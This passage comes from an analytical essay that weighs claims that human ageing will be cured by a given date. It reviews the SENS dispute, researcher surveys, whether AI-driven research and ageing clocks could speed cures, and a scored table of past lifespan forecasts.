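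In 2002 de Grey sided with the scientific establishment, although he is sometimes cast as its opponent in the dispute over SENS. Scientific American's *The Truth about Human Aging* (2002) introduces a statement by 51 researchers that warned the public about anti-ageing products. The conclusion, Scientific American's *Concluding Remarks*, holds that nothing then available had been shown to influence ageing, but that changing the processes behind it was "theoretically possible". Olshansky, Hayflick and Carnes, in *Authors and Endorsers*, list de Grey among the statement's endorsers. He disagreed with the authors about the speed of progress. In a comment on Fight Aging!'s *Replying to S. Jay Olshansky*, he recalled that he and a few others had urged them, without success, to delete every mention of the future rate of progress.

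By 2005 the dispute was also about whether SENS, Aubrey de Grey's plan for repairing the damage of ageing, was science. In *Science fact and the SENS agenda*, 28 researchers led by Huber Warner objected that none of the proposed therapies had ever extended the life of any animal, let alone all of them together. Killing senescent cells, one of the plan's seven repairs, has since lengthened the lives of mice, but nobody has combined all seven in any animal.

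*Technology Review*, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then set up a contest. The magazine and a foundation that de Grey had co-founded each pledged $10,000 to anyone who could show that SENS was too wrong to deserve learned debate, according to Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy*. In 2006, five judges, including the geneticist Craig Venter and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, considered three entries and decided that none had succeeded. Venter added that the supporters of SENS "have not made a compelling case for it", according to Fight Aging!'s *On the SENS Challenge Result*. The editor still gave the magazine's half of the money to the best entry, by Preston Estep and colleagues.

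The losing side disputed the verdict. In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, Estep (2006) objects that the panel included nobody with expertise in ageing, and that an untested plan mixing real science with speculation is extremely difficult to prove wrong. He also accuses de Grey of misreporting a mouse study, which de Grey had cited to show that a certain kind of genetic change slows down with age. According to Estep, the study's graphs show the change levelling off only in mutant mice, while in normal mice it increased at every age.

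Estep is right that the contest set his side a very hard task. An idea can deserve debate and still have one chance in a thousand of working, so de Grey's victory should barely change anyone's estimate of whether his plan will work. Nor does it support his suggestion in *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006) that the plan could give many people alive today lifespans of 1,000 years or more. But Estep's side also went too far in calling the whole plan pseudoscience. That implied its parts were not worth testing, and drug companies have since spent heavily on testing two of them.

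### A field that disagrees about what ageing is

Gladyshev and colleagues surveyed people at a 2022 scientific conference on ageing and received 103 responses. About 30 per cent of respondents were professors, 25 per cent postdoctoral researchers, 22 per cent graduate students and 14 per cent people in industry. They knew the field, but they were a small group from a single meeting, and many were early in their careers.

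No question had an answer that most respondents agreed on. About 30 per cent defined ageing as a loss of function over time, while others described it as a build-up of damage, a rise in the risk of death or a biological programme. About 30 per cent named damage as the cause, and six people said they did not know. Asked when ageing begins, 22 per cent chose the age of 20, but nearly half chose a point before birth, such as conception.

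Some of this disagreement is only about definitions. Someone who defines ageing by rising mortality will say it starts around puberty, while someone who defines it by molecular damage will say it starts in the embryo, even if they agree on every fact. Gladyshev and colleagues also found that most respondents shared a view of ageing as a harmful process that researchers can speed up or slow down.

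The respondents were also divided over whether average lifespan in developed countries would rise by at least ten years in the next twenty, with slightly more agreeing than disagreeing. That would be a gain of half a year per year, about twice the pace of the record line and half of escape velocity. Professors were less likely to agree than students and postdoctoral researchers, but the survey cannot show why. Professors may know more about how often promising results fail, or they may have grown attached to old assumptions.

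Disagreement about how to measure ageing is the most serious dispute for anyone trying to predict when a cure will arrive. If a drug completely stopped ageing in 1,000 people aged 60, whose risk of dying is about 1 per cent a year, about 20 would die within two years, compared with 21 in an untreated group of the same size. A trial of that size could not detect the difference. After ten years, about 96 would have died, compared with 150 in the untreated group, which would be convincing evidence. If researchers had to wait for deaths, Martin's cure by 2045 would have to be in trials by about 2035. Reversal would be detectable much sooner, because a drug that gave 60-year-olds the death risk of 40-year-olds would cut deaths in the first two years from 21 to about 3.

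Researchers hope to avoid waiting for deaths by using biomarkers, such as "clocks" that estimate a person's age from chemical marks on their DNA. But a biomarker can replace a count of deaths only if people agree on what it measures. Gladyshev and colleagues asked whether someone whose biological age falls after giving up smoking has been rejuvenated. The answers split into two camps, with only 13 people neutral. If a company announced in 2035 that it had made its patients ten years younger, half the field might not accept the claim.

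Disagreement about what causes ageing should also lower confidence that it will be cured by a particular date. Suppose a believer thinks repair has a 40% chance of stopping ageing by 2045 if accumulated damage is the main cause, but only a 5% chance if it is not. If she thinks the damage theory is 50% likely to be true, her overall estimate should be about 23%.

The gaps in our understanding of ageing are less of a problem for the claim that it will eventually be cured than for predictions of when, because medicine can sometimes change a process without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Someone may find a drug that greatly slows ageing by chance, while theorists still disagree about how ageing works, but nobody can predict when that would happen.

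## Does progress in AI make an early cure a reasonable expectation?

Most people who now give a date for a cure expect AI to find it. Human researchers disagree about what ageing is and how to measure it, but optimists think that machines able to reason better and faster will soon get past these disputes. Amodei made the fullest case for this in October 2024, in the essay that also called a lifespan of 150 "on trend". His argument runs as follows:

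1. AI will match the best human researchers, and millions of copies of it will work at once.
2. Biology advances slowly mainly because it is short of talent.
3. AI will therefore fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.
4. That much progress would include control of ageing.

The 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists. Amodei uses this term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can run experiments by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do. In 2024 he thought such a system might arrive as early as 2026, which would put the results between about 2031 and 2036. He also wrote that everything he was saying "could very easily be wrong".

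Since then Amodei has talked more about disease than about lifespan. Torres (2026) quotes two recent videos of him in a hostile piece, *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*. In one, Amodei says that cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. In the other, he says it might take five, ten or fifteen years, and that he doesn't know exactly. Brockman forecasts "significant strides" against disease within 12 to 18 months, though TechSpot remarks that people have been promising breakthroughs on that timescale since ChatGPT launched. Neither man gives a probability, and both could be right about disease even if ageing carried on much as before.

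### How good is AI at research?

In mathematics, AI has already met Amodei's standard. In November 2026 it proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in the subject. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the refutation's machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

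Biological ideas take longer to check. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins, with some help from specialised models, and that laboratory tests showed signs of binding across five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). This is an achievement because a protein that binds to the right target can become a drug. But somebody had to make and test the proteins to find out which ones bound, and much more work is needed to show that any of them can help a patient.

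Anthropic's best-known result in biology has a similar gap. In September 2026 the company said that about 950 copies of its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that a researcher formerly at the University of Copenhagen called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by a team there. In early October nobody yet knew what the system did, and finding out takes experiments.

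It is therefore reasonable to expect AI to match the best biologists at the thinking parts of their job. How much that would speed up medicine depends on how much of the delay comes from a lack of good ideas.

### Is biology short of talent?

Amodei thinks that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing or genome sequencing, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the progress in biology. He argues that better researchers could make ten times as many. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

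These arguments have some force, but they rely on examples of ideas that turned out well. CRISPR was at first one of many odd features of bacteria, and even a cleverer biologist would have needed experiments to tell which were useful. It looks like a missed opportunity only in hindsight. Scientists who make one great discovery also get more money and better students, which improves their chances of making another.

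Better research tools have also not been enough to make new drugs cheaper to develop. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. By 2010 the number was about one-eightieth of its 1950 level. This happened while chemists learned to make far more compounds and biologists learned to read DNA vastly faster.

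This history is a useful base rate for judging whether AI will transform medicine, though not a decisive one. Scannell and colleagues blame the decline partly on more cautious regulators and partly on the difficulty of improving on old drugs that already work well. The second problem hardly applies to ageing, because no existing drug treats it. The decline also seems to have stopped around 2010, too early for modern AI to have contributed much.

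So far AI has mainly sped up the early stages of drug development. PYMNTS reports that Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that AI was cutting drug discovery from years to months, but that several steps remained before patients would benefit. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1 trials, which test safety, a higher rate than usual. About 40 per cent passed Phase 2, which gives the first real indication of whether a drug works. That is roughly the normal rate, although only a few drugs had got that far.

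An example with round numbers shows why the success rate matters so much. Suppose each candidate costs $20 million to discover and $100 million to test in people, and one in ten succeeds. Each successful drug then costs $1.2 billion. If AI made discovery free, the cost would fall only to $1 billion. If AI instead doubled the success rate, the cost would fall to $600 million.

Amodei would reply that he imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" rather than a tool for one stage. It would do everything a biologist does, including choosing which processes in the body to target. Better choices should mean fewer failures, which outsiders can check. If AI is removing the main obstacle in medicine, drugs developed with it should start to pass Phase 2 much more often than other drugs do.

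### Can a century of research fit into ten years?

Amodei thinks some delays will remain however intelligent AI becomes, because cells and animals grow at their own pace, biological data are often poor, the body's chemistry is too complex to predict easily, and the law requires trials. He is very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in one year, but he is open to the idea that it could produce a thousand years' worth in five to ten.

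These views are consistent because some experiments depend on one another and others don't. Ten two-year experiments take 20 years if each builds on the last, however clever the researchers are, but only two years if they are independent and laboratories run them all at once. Amodei thinks that many of biology's major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent.

Research on ageing involves a lot of waiting that laboratories can't avoid in this way. A study of lifespan in mice takes two or three years. A treatment that works in mice must then go through trials in people, and the results of those trials affect what researchers try next in mice. Researchers could complete perhaps two such rounds in ten years.

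The history of rentosertib illustrates how much of a drug's development time comes after discovery. Insilico Medicine, which relies heavily on AI, designed the drug to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually affects older people. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company chose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, almost eleven years later. Insilico says it can produce a drug candidate from scratch in 9 to 18 months, but its founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that after discovery "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Even if an AI had produced the candidate overnight, the company would still have needed more than nine years to reach approval.

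Much of the time it takes to get a drug approved has nothing to do with biology. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the Phase 3 trial, the last before a drug can be approved, in July, and the first patient received a dose in September. Each of the 320 patients will take part for 52 weeks, but the company expects to need until November 2028 to enrol them all at about 50 sites, a rate of one patient per site every four months. Of the 48 months between the first dose and the hoped-for approval, enrolment takes 26 and the final patient's treatment takes 12. The other ten are for analysing the results, preparing the application and waiting for the regulator.

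This partly supports Amodei, because better organisation could shorten everything except the 12 months of treatment. He also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators can move fast when a treatment works very well, as they did with covid vaccines, which they approved in nine months. An economist replying in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) expects slower progress, arguing that human failings and legal constraints will limit it more than Amodei supposes. Rentosertib's timetable fits that view too. AI can write a better trial protocol, but faster trials also depend on governments changing the rules and patients volunteering.

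Covid vaccines are also an unusually favourable comparison. The disease was spreading so fast that Pfizer's trial recorded enough infections to test the vaccine within four months. A trial of a drug against ageing would take much longer, because few 60-year-olds die in any one year.

A very large trial can make up for some of this. Suppose 200,000 people aged 60 take part, and half of them receive a drug that completely stops ageing. After two years, about 1,990 people on the drug would have died, compared with 2,090 of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After three years, the figures would be about 2,970 and 3,290, a convincing difference. Spending more on a trial can therefore save several years. But nobody should give a new drug to 100,000 healthy people until smaller trials, which also take years, have shown that it is safe.

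### How a biomarker could shorten the wait

Amodei guesses that the most important thing the field needs may be a reliable biomarker of ageing, so that researchers wouldn't have to wait for people to die to learn whether a treatment works. He adds that the biomarker must be "non-Goodhart-able", a reference to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. For example, a company could develop a drug that improves a biomarker without making anyone live longer.

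The leading candidates include protein clocks. As Xiao, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Proteomic aging clocks in epidemiological studies*, explain, these are statistical models that estimate biological age from large numbers of proteins. Before researchers can use a clock in place of deaths, they need to establish three things:

- People whose clock reading is high for their age fall ill and die sooner.
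- A treatment can lower the reading.
- Across several trials, the treatments that lower the reading most also lengthen life most.

Protein clocks predict health outcomes well. *Associations of proteomic age clocks with lifestyle risk factors, incident chronic diseases* (Robinson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared their readings with later illness and death in two European cohorts. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports that such clocks predict mortality and common diseases of old age in large and varied populations.

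But a good predictor can be a bad guide to treatment. In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and they had drugs to suppress those beats. When researchers tested the drugs in a large trial, patients on two of them died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo.

Researchers therefore have to show that a lower reading means a longer life, which is the slowest part. They need treatments that lengthen life, and they have to wait for deaths, which is the delay they wanted to avoid. They can save time by testing stored blood from old trials in which the deaths have already happened, but a clock that passes this test on heart drugs may only measure the risk of heart disease. Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* describes work on existing trials and warns that any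 clock might overstate or understate a treatment's effect in a way that nobody can know in advance.

With a validated ageing clock, researchers could compare dozens of treatments in trials lasting months, and AI could use each set of results to design the next treatment. AI can also help to build better clocks, but it can't supply the years of follow-up needed to show whether a clock is right.

### Did rentosertib make patients younger?

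Researchers recently applied these clocks to an early trial of rentosertib, in which 71 patients in China took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, those on 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The researchers measured about 2,800 proteins in the blood of 42 of the patients and applied six clocks. All six gave lower ages for patients on the drug. The Next Web reports that the largest effect came at week four, in patients taking 30 milligrams twice a day. The clocks designed to estimate age in years put them 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected.

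Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, was impressed that the clocks agreed because, he said, they shared neither features nor training data. But in the published *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's referees objects that the clocks use many of the same proteins and learned from similar outcomes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the change is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Of 54 comparisons, 21 were statistically significant, compared with an average of 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the data at random.

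It is much less clear that the clocks were measuring ageing. Lung fibrosis disturbs many of the proteins the clocks use, so a drug that helped the lungs could make the blood look younger without affecting ageing. The researchers replied that the group whose lungs improved most was not the group whose clock readings fell most consistently. The referee answered that this could be noise in a small study, and called the findings "entirely consistent with pure disease modification".

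There are other reasons for caution. Öz (2026) notes in *AI-Designed Drug Makes Patients' Blood Look Biologically Younger, Study Shows* that the apparent rejuvenation stopped increasing after week four. On some clocks it partly reversed by week 12, though the patients were still taking the drug. The analysis left out people who had dropped out because of severe side effects, which may have made the results look better than they were. Insilico also uses ageing clocks to find its drug targets. If it then uses clocks to judge the drugs, it risks producing drugs that are good at changing clock readings, as Amodei warned.

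The researchers toned down their claims in response to the referees and now present the study as a source of hypotheses. Another referee still thought it valuable because the only way to learn whether clocks are useful is to try them in real trials, which seems right. The Phase 3 trial will collect more protein data, but it can't settle the question either, because everyone in it has the lung disease. The drug may also fail. *AI Meets IPF* reports that several others for the same disease have failed in late-stage trials over the past decade.

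Zhavoronkov is much less optimistic than Amodei. In the Wall Street Journal interview *Insilico’s Co-CEO Has Big Hopes* (Negrin Ochoa, 2026), he called the idea that AI has brought doubled lifespans close "absolute nonsense", and said that no drug has been clinically proven to extend life. His claim about drugs is too strong if taken literally, since statins have lengthened the lives of many heart patients, but no trial has shown that a drug lengthens life by slowing ageing. Zhavoronkov thinks it would take a decade to prove that rentosertib does so, if regulators approve it as a lung treatment.

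Amodei, Brockman and Zhavoronkov all lead companies that benefit from optimism about AI and medicine, which is a reason to discount their more hopeful forecasts somewhat. It is also a reason to take Zhavoronkov's scepticism seriously, since he would gain from saying the opposite.

### Would a century of progress be enough?

Suppose AI compresses a century of biology into a decade, as Amodei expects. People would then control ageing only if researchers would have learned to do so in that century without AI. If unaided researchers had a 30 per cent chance of controlling ageing by 2125, perfect compression would give the same chance within the decade. AI would bring the date forward by 90 years without making success more likely. Amodei accepts part of this point. He hopes that people who live to 150 might reach escape velocity, but says there is "certainly no guarantee this is biologically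 possible".

Elon Musk is more confident. TechSpot reports his argument that nobody has an old left arm and a young right arm, so ageing must follow a programme, which people could change. But the parts of a body could age together without a programme. Natural selection does little to keep an arm in good repair for 200 years if the heart fails at 80. If that is the explanation, there is no single programme to rewrite, and doctors would have to repair many organs separately. A very capable AI might manage this, but it would need many more experiments.

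Progress in AI therefore gives little support to the claim that ageing can be stopped, because none of its results so far show whether anyone can restore an old human body. It supports more strongly the claim that ageing will be stopped some day, because AI could keep working on the problem cheaply for as long as it takes and could try approaches that no human team has time for. But Amodei warns that the risks of powerful AI could prevent everything he hopes for.

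Progress in AI most helps claims that a cure will come by a given date. In the three-step example, Martin's chance of a cure by 2045 was 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.12. AI might raise the chance of success in mice from 0.8 to 0.95 by producing many more candidates. More candidates also make it likelier that at least one works in people, so that chance might rise from 0.5 to 0.6. If these results came years earlier, companies would have more time to get a treatment to patients by 2045, and the chance of doing so might double from 0.3 to 0.6. The overall chance would then be about 0.34. These numbers are again only illustrative, but someone who expects AI to speed up research a great deal could reasonably have a credence several times higher than someone who doesn't. Reaching Martin's 0.9 would take evidence that AI can also predict what happens in human bodies, or a biomarker that makes waiting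 unnecessary.

For the personal claim, the value of an earlier cure depends on the believer's age. If AI brought a cure forward from 2080 to 2050, a person who is 40 today could receive it at 64 instead of 94, while Kurzweil would be 102 in 2050.

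## How accurate have past forecasts about human lifespan been?

Martin is far from the first to give a date for a cure. Scientists and enthusiasts have done so since at least the 1960s, while other experts have said that people were already living about as long as they ever would. Many of the dates have passed, and whole populations have outlived many of the limits those experts set, so both kinds of forecast can be checked.

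### The optimists' dates

The most careful early forecast was the RAND Corporation's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. This is meant to let people change their minds without giving way to whoever argues loudest. Panels of about 15 people went through four rounds. One development the science panel considered was chemical control of ageing that would add 50 years to the lifespan. Each expert gave the year by which the chance of this would reach 50 per cent, and the median fell between 2020 and 2100.

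The panel is therefore not clearly wrong yet, and its record on other subjects is mixed. It expected fusion power by 1986 and general immunisation against bacteria and viruses by 1994, and neither exists. But it expected doctors to be able to correct some hereditary defects by 2000 by altering genes, and that year French doctors reported the first clear success, in children whose immune systems did not work.

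The answers also show how uncertain experts can be about dates. When the median answer was 30 years away, the middle half typically ranged from about 20 to 50 years away. Experts who gave one date for even odds and another for 90 per cent confidence usually put the second about 1.8 times as far off. If de Grey's 2021 forecast of an even chance of escape velocity by 2036 followed the same pattern, his 90 per cent date would be 2048.

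Individual forecasters were often bolder. Sullivan's *Longer life span, mainly for the affluent* reports that in 1971 Leon Kass of the US National Academy of Sciences said some people's "useful" lives might be 20 to 40 years longer by 2000 if scientists pursued ageing research "full tilt". American life expectancy at 65 rose by only about two and a half years between 1970 and 2000. Kass worried that only the rich would get the treatments, and he later became a leading opponent of life extension, so wishful thinking does not explain every optimistic forecast.

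Fight Aging!'s *Learning From the Past*, written by an advocate of life extension in 2009, quotes a late-1970s essay by the novelist Robert Anton Wilson. According to Wilson, many "sober and cautious scientists" thought the human lifespan could be doubled, tripled or extended indefinitely within a generation. He noted that the chemist Johan Bjorksten had spoken of 140 years in 1973 and 800 years in 1977. Wilson, who died at 74, took the increase as a sign of how fast the science was moving, but nobody had slowed ageing in anyone during those four years.

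The advocate argues that his own generation can expect to do better because laboratories in the 1970s were inadequate, whereas by 2009 one graduate student could do in months what had once taken a whole laboratory years. That is a real difference, but Wilson had also thought that his field had advanced more since 1970 than in all previous history. The advocate adds that if he dies too soon, it will be because too few people funded the research, not because the technology was inadequate. He has decided in advance to explain a failure in a way that would not require him to change his view of the science.

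Melov and Lithgow's bar-napkin predictions of the 1990s failed, and so did one by the American doctor Michael Fossel. In *Reversing Human Aging* (1997), he expected people to extend the healthy lifespan indefinitely "within the next two decades", or by 2017.

### De Grey's mice and Kurzweil's dates

In 2004 de Grey made a forecast that was unusually easy to check. He saw a high probability that researchers would achieve "robust mouse rejuvenation" within ten years, given perhaps $100 million a year. This meant taking mice of a long-lived strain, two-thirds of the way through a normal lifespan, and tripling their remaining time. Mice that normally live three years, for example, would be treated from age two and have to live to five. He admitted that his ten-year estimate "could be way off". He thought effective treatments for people were at least 25 years away and could take 100.

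By 2014, nobody had produced the mice de Grey forecast, but his forecast was never tested because the project did not get the funding it depended on. In 2009 the Fight Aging! advocate was still describing the project as a ten-year proposal costing a billion dollars, and de Grey's foundation spent only a few million dollars a year in the 2010s.

The field has since received much more money, mostly for other approaches. According to a 2022 paper quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Back to Debating Limits to Human Life Span Again*, the company Altos Labs alone started with $3 billion, but researchers had still not radically extended the maximum lifespan of any vertebrate. A reader cited in reply an experiment in which old mice received bone marrow from young ones and survived 2.8 times as long from the start of treatment. But these mice were near the end of their lives, so their maximum lifespan rose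 by only 28 per cent. In 2023 de Grey's new foundation began testing four treatments together in 1,000 mice, and it has not reported anything close to a trebling.

De Grey's forecast depended on "adequate and focused" funding, so he could say that Altos's billions went to the wrong research. He might be right, but a forecast can't be shown to be wrong if the forecaster can decide afterwards whether the funding was of the right kind.

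Kurzweil's forecasts have no such condition. Friend reports that he predicted decades ago that ageing would be "dramatically slowed" by 2029. In a 2016 interview he expected escape velocity around 2029, in 2024 around 2030, and by July 2026, according to Gefen, around 2032. His date was 13 years away in 2016 and is about six years away now, so critics who sometimes say that a cure is always the same distance away are not quite right about him. But the date has moved back two years in the past two years, and if that continues it will never arrive.

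### Ceilings on life expectancy

Pessimists have repeatedly been wrong too, as Oeppen and Vaupel pointed out. In 1928 Louis Dublin, a statistician at an American insurance company, calculated that life expectancy could not rise above 64.75 years without some radical innovation. He had no figures for New Zealand, where women's life expectancy had passed that limit in 1921.

Later experts used more elaborate methods. In 1952 the French demographer Jean Bourgeois-Pichat divided deaths into those with outside causes, such as infections and accidents, which society might prevent, and those with internal causes, which it could not. Removing the preventable deaths gave a limit of about 78 years for women's life expectancy, which Scandinavian women passed in the 1970s. Wilmoth's *In Search of Limits* identifies two flaws in the method. Old people die of infections and accidents more often because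 their bodies are weaker, so these deaths also have internal causes. And death rates from supposedly internal causes, such as heart disease, vary greatly between countries and over time.

In 1980 the American doctor James Fries predicted that average lifespan would stop rising at about 85. Life expectancy at birth was increasing faster than the average age at death of people who had already grown old. Fries extended both trends as straight lines, which met at that age in 2045. Wilmoth objects that nothing in the data explains why the lines should suddenly merge and go flat, and that they might curve and never meet.

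Life expectancy for Japanese women passed 85 in 2002, 43 years before Fries's date of 2045, so his limit was too low for the longest-lived women in the world. But Fries was writing about American men and women together. Their life expectancy is still only about 79 and may not reach 85 by 2045.

Olshansky and colleagues made a similar forecast in 1990, writing that people aged 50 should not expect to live more than another 35 years on average unless scientists learned to control the rate of ageing. Japanese women exceeded that in 1996, although scientists still could not control ageing. The researchers also thought that life expectancy at birth was unlikely to pass 85. After 36 years, almost no country has passed that figure for men and women combined. This forecast has held up considerably better than Dublin's ceiling, which was already out of date when he published it.

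In the early 1990s the American biologist Denham Harman wrote in *A Major National Program Is Needed To Solve The Mysteries Of Aging* that the century's rise in life expectancy "has almost reached an end" in developed countries. He used this to argue that governments should study ageing itself, because curing one disease at a time was becoming futile. Life expectancy has since risen by about four years in the United States and by more than five for Japanese women. Harman was wrong that the rise had almost ended, though both gains have been slower than those of the early twentieth century.

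### Limits on the longest life

A limit on the age an individual can reach is much harder to check than a limit on the average, because it concerns only a handful of people. It also doesn't indicate how many people get close to it.

Some of these limits were wrong from the start. Wilmoth quotes a 1985 paper's claim that the maximum human lifespan had stayed at around 100 years "across time, races, and civilizations". People had already lived longer than that. In Sweden, which has the best long records, the highest age at death each year rose from about 101 in the 1860s to about 108 in the 1990s. In Scientific American's *Pushing Life's Limits*, Wilmoth calls the idea of a fixed maximum of 115 or 120 a "legend".

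In 2016 three American researchers revived the idea of a fixed limit. Their paper argued that the age of the world's oldest person to die each year had levelled off at around 115, with Calment, who died at 122 in 1997, as an exception. It put the chance of anyone passing 125 in a given year below 1 in 10,000. PBH Network's *Controversial Paper Claims To Uncover The Limit Of The Human Lifespan* reports this conclusion as a limit of 115, an age Calment had already passed. Other researchers reanalysed the same data and found no fixed limit. Several people have lived past 115 since 2016, including Kane Tanaka of Japan, who reached 119. But nobody has beaten Calment's record in the 29 years since her death, although far more people now reach 100.

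This fits a limit near 120, but it also fits very high death rates with no limit. If about half of those still alive die each year after 110, only about one in 4,000 people who reach 110 will reach 122, and a single exceptional life can remain the record for decades. Hayflick (2011), in *The Likelihood and Consequences of "Living to 100"*, puts the maximum at about 125 and thinks it has not changed for 100,000 years. No one has reached that age, so he may be right. Wilmoth points out that nobody can refute a limit far beyond any age yet reached, and that the useful question is whether a limit is in sight.

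### Scoring both sides

The table gives the main forecasts and how they stood at the end of 2026.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND panel, 1964 | Drugs add 50 years to lifespan | Median between 2020 and 2100 | Not yet |
| Kass, 1971 | 20–40 more useful years for some people, if research goes full tilt | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Bjorksten, 1977 | Lives of 800 years | No date | No sign of it |
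| Lithgow and Melov, 1990s | Mammals' lifespans at least double | Within five years | Wrong |
| Fossel, 1997 | Healthy lifespan extended indefinitely | 2017 | Wrong |
| De Grey, 2004 | Remaining life of mice trebled, given $100 million a year | 2014 | Did not happen; no funding |
| De Grey, 2021 | 50% chance of escape velocity | 2036 | Not due |
| Kurzweil, 2016, 2024 and 2026 | Escape velocity | 2029, then 2030, then 2032 | Not due |
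| Dublin, 1928 | Life expectancy stays below 64.75 | Always | Already wrong in 1921 |
| Bourgeois-Pichat, 1952 | Women's life expectancy stays below about 78 | Always | Wrong by the 1970s |
| Fries, 1980 | Life expectancy stops at 85 | 2045 | Japanese women passed 85 in 2002 |
| Olshansky and colleagues, 1990 | No more than 35 further years at age 50, unless medicine controls ageing | Always | Japanese women passed it in 1996 |
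| Harman, early 1990s | Rise in life expectancy almost over | Soon | Slower, but not over |
| Hayflick, 2011 | Nobody lives much past 125 | Always | Still stands |

Every optimistic forecast in the table whose date has passed was wrong, and most of the limits proposed by pessimists have been exceeded, but the errors differ greatly in size. Japanese women now live about two years longer on average than the limit of 85 that Fries proposed, whereas Fossel expected people to live for centuries. Extending the trend in record life expectancy from 2000 would have given a forecast about two years too high by 2017. This record favours forecasting slow, continuing gains over predicting either a fixed limit or a cure for ageing.

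De Grey's forecast depended on funding that never came, so we can learn little about his science from its failure. Olshansky and colleagues made an exception to their limit for treatments that control ageing. No such treatment arrived, and Japanese women passed the limit anyway, so that forecast was tested and failed. Olshansky still makes the same exception, so his position doesn't rule out someone stopping ageing in 2040.

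Critics sometimes call a forecast wrong before it is due. According to Hayflick, the geneticist Francis Collins predicted in 2000 that scientists would know all the genes involved in human ageing within 30 years. Hayflick called this a "failed prognostication" in 2011, 19 years before the deadline. He may be proved right, but he could not have known it then. It is also too early to count Kurzweil's forecast for 2032 as a failure.

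A bigger problem is that these forecasts are not a random sample. People remember Bjorksten's 800 years because it sounds absurd, and Oeppen and Vaupel were looking for supposed limits on life expectancy that had been exceeded. Scientists who said in 1975 that they had no idea when ageing would be cured left no forecast to quote. A fair test would need a complete list of the forecasts published in some period, compiled before anyone checked the results. The RAND study comes closest, since Gordon and Helmer published their whole panel's views on a long list of developments.

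This affects any estimate, based on the record, of the next forecast's chance of success. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for someone who starts with no idea of the success rate: after *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success next time is 1/(*n* + 2). Four optimists in the table gave dates that have passed and were wrong, so the rule would give the next one a chance of one in six. If a thorough search found 30 such failures, the chance would fall to one in 32. Neither figure is very reliable, because the forecasts were about different things and some depended on funding. But Martin's 90 per cent is far above both, so he needs strong evidence that his forecast is unlike the earlier ones.

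### Do forecasters put the cure inside their own lifetimes?

Hayflick says that for thousands of years a way to lengthen life "has always been 20 years in the future". Some people also suspect that forecasters choose a date for the breakthrough just early enough to save their own lives.

In 2007 the technology writer Kevin Kelly used the name "Maes-Garreau law" for the idea that people tend to predict that a technology they long for will arrive just before they are likely to die. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had noticed this pattern among colleagues who hoped to copy their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she compared the dates they had predicted for this with the years in which they would turn 70, and found that the two roughly matched. The journalist Joel Garreau had made similar observations.

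To test the law, a researcher needs many forecasts and the age of each forecaster. If the law holds, older people should expect the technology sooner. A 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 should put it a little under 50 years away, and a 70-year-old a little under ten. If people just tend to say "20 years", both will give that answer. A few forecasts from middle-aged people can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a 55-year-old who says "20 years" is also naming a date she expects to live to see.

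Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala ran this test on forecasts of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They found 95 forecasts with usable dates and, where they knew a forecaster's age, compared the date with that person's life expectancy. The dates did not cluster just before the forecasters' expected deaths. But more than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away, and experts gave much the same dates as everyone else. This pattern is closer to Hayflick's complaint than to the Maes-Garreau law.

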